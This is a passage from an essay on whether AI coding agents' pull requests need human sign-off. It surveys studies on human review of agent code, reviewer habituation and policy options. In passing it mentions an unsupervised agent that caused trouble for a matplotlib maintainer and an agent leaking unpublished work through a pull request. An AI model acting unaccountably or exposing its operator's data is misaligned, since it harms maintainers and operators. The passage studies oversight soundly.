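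Some contributions create hardly any later duties. A maintainer who merges a spelling correction in a manual is unlikely to need the contributor again. A bigger change needs upkeep, but the project takes that on when it merges the code, and an unpaid contributor can leave whether or not they signed off.

Maintainers need someone to talk to before they merge. *Context for the Agent, Ownership for the Human*, published by Continue, a company that makes AI coding tools, summarises a common complaint about AI pull requests as "nobody is home". The code looks fine and the tests pass, but no one follows up. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners, found that before reviewing AI-written code, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it.

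Agents can already do some of the work these duties involve. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, read 60 pull requests by agents, half of them merged. In 32 of the 60, reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent revised the code to meet it. Projects merged 30 of those 32. An agent that responds to feedback within minutes may be more useful than a person who has lost interest.

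But an agent can do the work without being accountable to anyone for it, because it loses nothing by breaking a promise and its operator can switch it off before the next question arrives. A company can take on a lasting duty, as GitHub does by providing Dependabot. The second premise therefore supports having a person or an organisation responsible for each agent, but it doesn't show that somebody has to approve each patch.

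An operator may also be responsible for an agent's contributions without signing off on them. GitHub's terms already make the owner of a machine account responsible for what it does, and the operator of the matplotlib agent deserved blame for leaving it unsupervised. But Shambaugh had no way to reach that operator. A name and a working contact address on the account's profile would have solved this for every patch the agent sent. If a project only wants someone it can hold responsible, registering agents would be enough. Requiring sign-off on each contribution makes sense only if the project also wants someone to check it before a volunteer has to.

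### Signing without reading

A maintainer can see that a contributor signed a patch but not whether she read it. Other parts of the pull request also provide limited evidence of checking. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether pull requests contained suitable evidence that someone or something had checked the change. Two people labelled 25 pull requests by hand, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI-based tool matched the final labels between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the kind of evidence, which was below the 80% minimum the researchers had set.

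Asking contributors to explain the code is a better test, but they can paste the question into a chatbot. LLVM's policy discourages this, though its maintainers can't see whether a contributor has done it.

Supporters of sign-off can reply that a signature is useful even if nobody read the patch. People who sign a contract without reading it are still bound by it, and knowing this gives them a reason to read it. This argument is convincing when the signer is a regular contributor or a company with a reputation to protect, but much weaker when the signer is a stranger with a new account.

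A human name can also help a patch get merged even if that person hasn't read it. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a deletion that maintainers of crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, merged when a person submitted it. The same deletion from a bot account stalled because nobody approved it. Across the project, someone other than the author approved 205 of 284 human pull requests but only 31 of 283 from agents. Maintainers may reasonably have preferred a contributor they could question. But if a human name makes approval that much more likely, operators have a reason to submit patches they haven't read under their own names.

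### How often people look at agents' code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular subset, though people may have read some of these without leaving a record. People had reviewed about 16%, and the remaining 23% had reviews only from AI tools.

Much of this comes from the kinds of projects in the sample. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. Projects evidently also accept a lot of human code without a recorded human review. But in those repositories, about 26% of human review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's.

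The records don't show whether a developer read her agent's patch carefully before opening a pull request. They can also overstate oversight, since a comment of just "looks good to me" counts as a review. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged agent pull requests and found that 288 (79%) had no visible exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer. Some of these were probably good patches that needed no discussion.

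*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the figure for people's pull requests. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, however, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author.

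Reviewers may also become less demanding with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests, written by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In the same repositories, approval of human pull requests didn't rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found a similar pattern among reviewers of Copilot's and Devin's work.

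Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, but they didn't measure code quality directly. The agents were updated during those months, so reviewers may have approved more because there was less to criticise. These results don't contradict the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found, because more agent pull requests could get a human review even as each review becomes less thorough.

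### Whether readers catch mistakes

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, directly tested how well programmers judge these assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result has some property. In principle, developers could review a few assertions instead of the whole program, if they can tell good ones from bad.

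In one of the paper's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. An AI-written assertion checks the answer by comparing pairs of numbers, but it skips pairs with equal values. If a list contains 5 twice, the correct answer is yes, because the distance is zero. The assertion skips that pair, so it flags the correct answer as a mistake. The AI should have written it to skip only comparisons of an item with itself.

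In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. With poor explanations, the programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none.

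These rates would make approval a weak filter. If ten of 100 assertions were wrong, a programmer would approve about 67 of the 90 correct ones and five of the wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% to about 7% among those she approved, and she would reject about 23 correct ones. The participants answered an online survey about unfamiliar functions, so contributors who know a project and can run its code may do considerably better. Still, a maintainer could not have used the survey participants' confidence to tell which approvals were mistaken.

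Believing that AI wrote a piece of code doesn't necessarily make people read it more thoroughly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time looking at those parts, up to 60% more when the code was complex. But the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure how closely they read, barely changed. The study didn't measure how many faults reviewers found, so the extra time may still have helped.

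*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct. It also reports that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who watches for trouble and steps in may supervise an agent better than someone who clicks "approve" every time, but this leaves no record that a person signed off.

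### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

If people miss half of the mistakes, a project might do better to ask for evidence that a machine can check. LLVM's policy gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's rewritten code preserves the behaviour of the original, and calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". A careful reviewer couldn't offer the same assurance, and her sign-off would add little to the evidence that the rewrite is correct.

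A proof covers only the statement it proves, though. When an agent writes both the code and the statement, someone still has to judge whether the statement describes what the maintainers want. Kaufman and Murali's participants did very badly at a similar task. Tests have the same limitation, and it is worse for them. In one study of agents' performance fixes, most of the supporting tests also passed on the unfixed code. A test that fails before the change and passes afterwards is much better evidence, and the kernel's maintainers encourage contributors to supply one by requiring a reproducer.

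AI reviewers are less convincing substitutes for human sign-off. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of agent pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. People may have chosen to review the more promising ones, so this doesn't show that human review improved them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but didn't find more of the serious ones or save time.

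Machine-checked evidence weakens the case for requiring a person to vouch that code is correct. The other reasons for requiring human sign-off mostly still hold, because a proof can't establish that the code is free of copied material, that the maintainers want it, or that anyone will answer questions about it later.

### When reading costs more than it saves

Reading an agent's patches before submitting them can take more time than it saves. Suppose a contributor spends ten minutes reading each patch, and catches and withholds half of the bad ones, while a maintainer spends 20 minutes on each patch submitted. If nine patches in ten are bad, the contributor spends 100 minutes reading ten of them and saves the maintainer 90 minutes. The total time hardly changes, but the work moves to the person who chose to run the agent, which is the main purpose of LLVM's rule. If only one patch in ten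 is bad, the same 100 minutes of reading saves the maintainer just ten minutes.

As agents improve, requiring a human to read their work before it is submitted becomes harder to justify as a way to catch mistakes, but it may still be worthwhile as a limit on volume. An operator who has to read everything can't send hundreds of patches in a night, even if she never spots an error. Whoever opened 20 pull requests in 15 minutes had an average of 45 seconds to read each one, unless they had read them all beforehand.

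Large changes can make thorough reading impossible. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who reported that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 300 lines an hour, reading them would take 33 to 67 hours. The same paper cites evidence that experienced developers instead control agents by writing instructions, approving plans and checking results. A developer who works this way could honestly sign off on the design and the tests, but not on every line.

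### Five contributions

Reviewers already ask for more explanation when a change is riskier. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked practitioners whether they would accept changes without further explanation if the changes had passed the automated tests. The table gives the percentages who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
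| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Refactoring said to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned explanation by a human, so part of each gap may come from how the questions were asked. But in both columns, practitioners were far more willing to accept cleanup and documentation than security-sensitive code, whoever wrote it.

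No one needs to approve a Dependabot pull request before it is sent, because the project's maintainers turned the bot on. GitHub is responsible for the bot, and the project decides whether to merge. Reading the pull request before it is sent might not help much, because it may change only a version number, while any malicious code would be in the library being updated. In a similar case, LLVM's project council approved an exception to the project's human-review rule for a bot that uses language models to maintain some build files. The council considers any other exception individually.

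A maintainer can probably check a one-line typo fix faster than she can ask who approved it. A signature certifying the fix's origin is also of little use, since a single corrected word is unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright. Typo fixes become a problem when an agent sends fifty of them one at a time. Requiring the operator to select the useful ones and combine them would save more work than requiring a signature on each. Some small fixes are unwelcome even with sign-off. LLVM, for example, forbids people to use AI on issues reserved for beginners, even if they review the result.

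When organisers can rerun a leaderboard entry, a human's signature adds no information about its score. They may still need to ask where a method came from or why an unusual step follows the rules, so a contact address is useful. The agent's operator has her own reason to approve each entry, since the agent can reveal unpublished work, as in pull request #287. She has to protect that work with her own controls rather than rely on the contest's rules.

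An urgent security fix is the strongest case for skipping a human check, because users remain exposed during the wait. But a public pull request from an agent would show attackers where the flaw is before anyone could install the fix. A person therefore has to decide whether to report it privately, which can take minutes and doesn't require understanding the whole patch. If the reporter can't be found, a maintainer can reproduce the flaw and take responsibility for a fix.

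A large new feature creates the most work after the merge, so it most needs somebody who understands it, but it is also the contribution a person is least likely to read in full. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a study in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent. A contributor who signs off on a large feature may therefore intend to maintain it but be unable to. Agreeing on the design with the maintainers beforehand, as McGugan requires, at least ensures that the maintainers want the feature and have thought about its upkeep, but the feature still needs a contributor who knows the code well enough to repair it.

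### Quotas, deposits, separate channels and scaled sign-off

A quota limits submissions without requiring anyone to prove they read them. Kilo Code, a coding agent project, asks contributors to open no more than three pull requests at a time. GitHub's caps can enforce such a limit and are meant to make contributors send only their best patches. But an agent can choose those patches for its operator, and a quota doesn't give maintainers a person to question about the pull requests they receive.

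A deposit would charge contributors for wasting reviewers' time, even if they lied about having read the code. Suppose a contributor pays $20 with each pull request and gets the money back unless the maintainers judge the submission to be slop. Someone who loses nine deposits in ten would pay an average of $18 per submission, while a careful contributor who loses one in ten would pay $2.

Deposits have serious drawbacks. Hora and colleagues found no deposit requirements among the ten kinds of countermeasures in the policies they studied. A beginner may not have $20 to spare, while a company running thousands of agents would hardly notice it. Maintainers would have to handle payments and disputes, and contributors might suspect them of rejecting work to keep the money. Giving forfeited deposits to a charity would remove that suspicion but not the other problems.

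Projects could also give agents a separate channel that maintainers read only when they have time. People's contributions would no longer wait behind large numbers of automated ones, and agents could still offer useful fixes. Some reviewers already do roughly this. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 13.4% of respondents said they now leave AI-written pull requests until last. But if maintainers neglect the channel, operators have a reason to submit their agents' work under their own names, as the outcome of the two identical deletions at crewAI suggests. The channel would work better if maintainers checked it regularly and accepted good patches from it.

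If sign-off were scaled to risk, routine changes would need to pass only automated checks, while serious ones would need approval from a knowledgeable person. Agarwal and colleagues found support for this in practitioners' blogs and forum posts about code review. They hypothesize from these posts that requiring human approval only for important changes will shorten waiting times and requiring it for every change will lengthen them, but they haven't tested this.

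The evidence a project requires can vary with the risk too. One respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* would ask anyone submitting AI-written database changes for the query plan, the size of the table used for testing, and instructions for undoing the change. An agent can supply all three, and they are easier for a reviewer to check than whether a person read the code.

The hard part is deciding which changes are serious, because a sender has an incentive to call her change routine and may sincerely believe it is. The largest gap in the survey was for refactoring that supposedly left the program's behaviour unchanged, where a wrong description could hide the fault a reviewer needs to find. Projects can base the requirement on which files a change touches rather than on the sender's description, so that any change to the login code needs a person who can explain it. The sender then couldn't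 lower the requirement just by relabelling the change, but the rule would still misjudge some changes, because a harmless-looking edit elsewhere can affect the login code.
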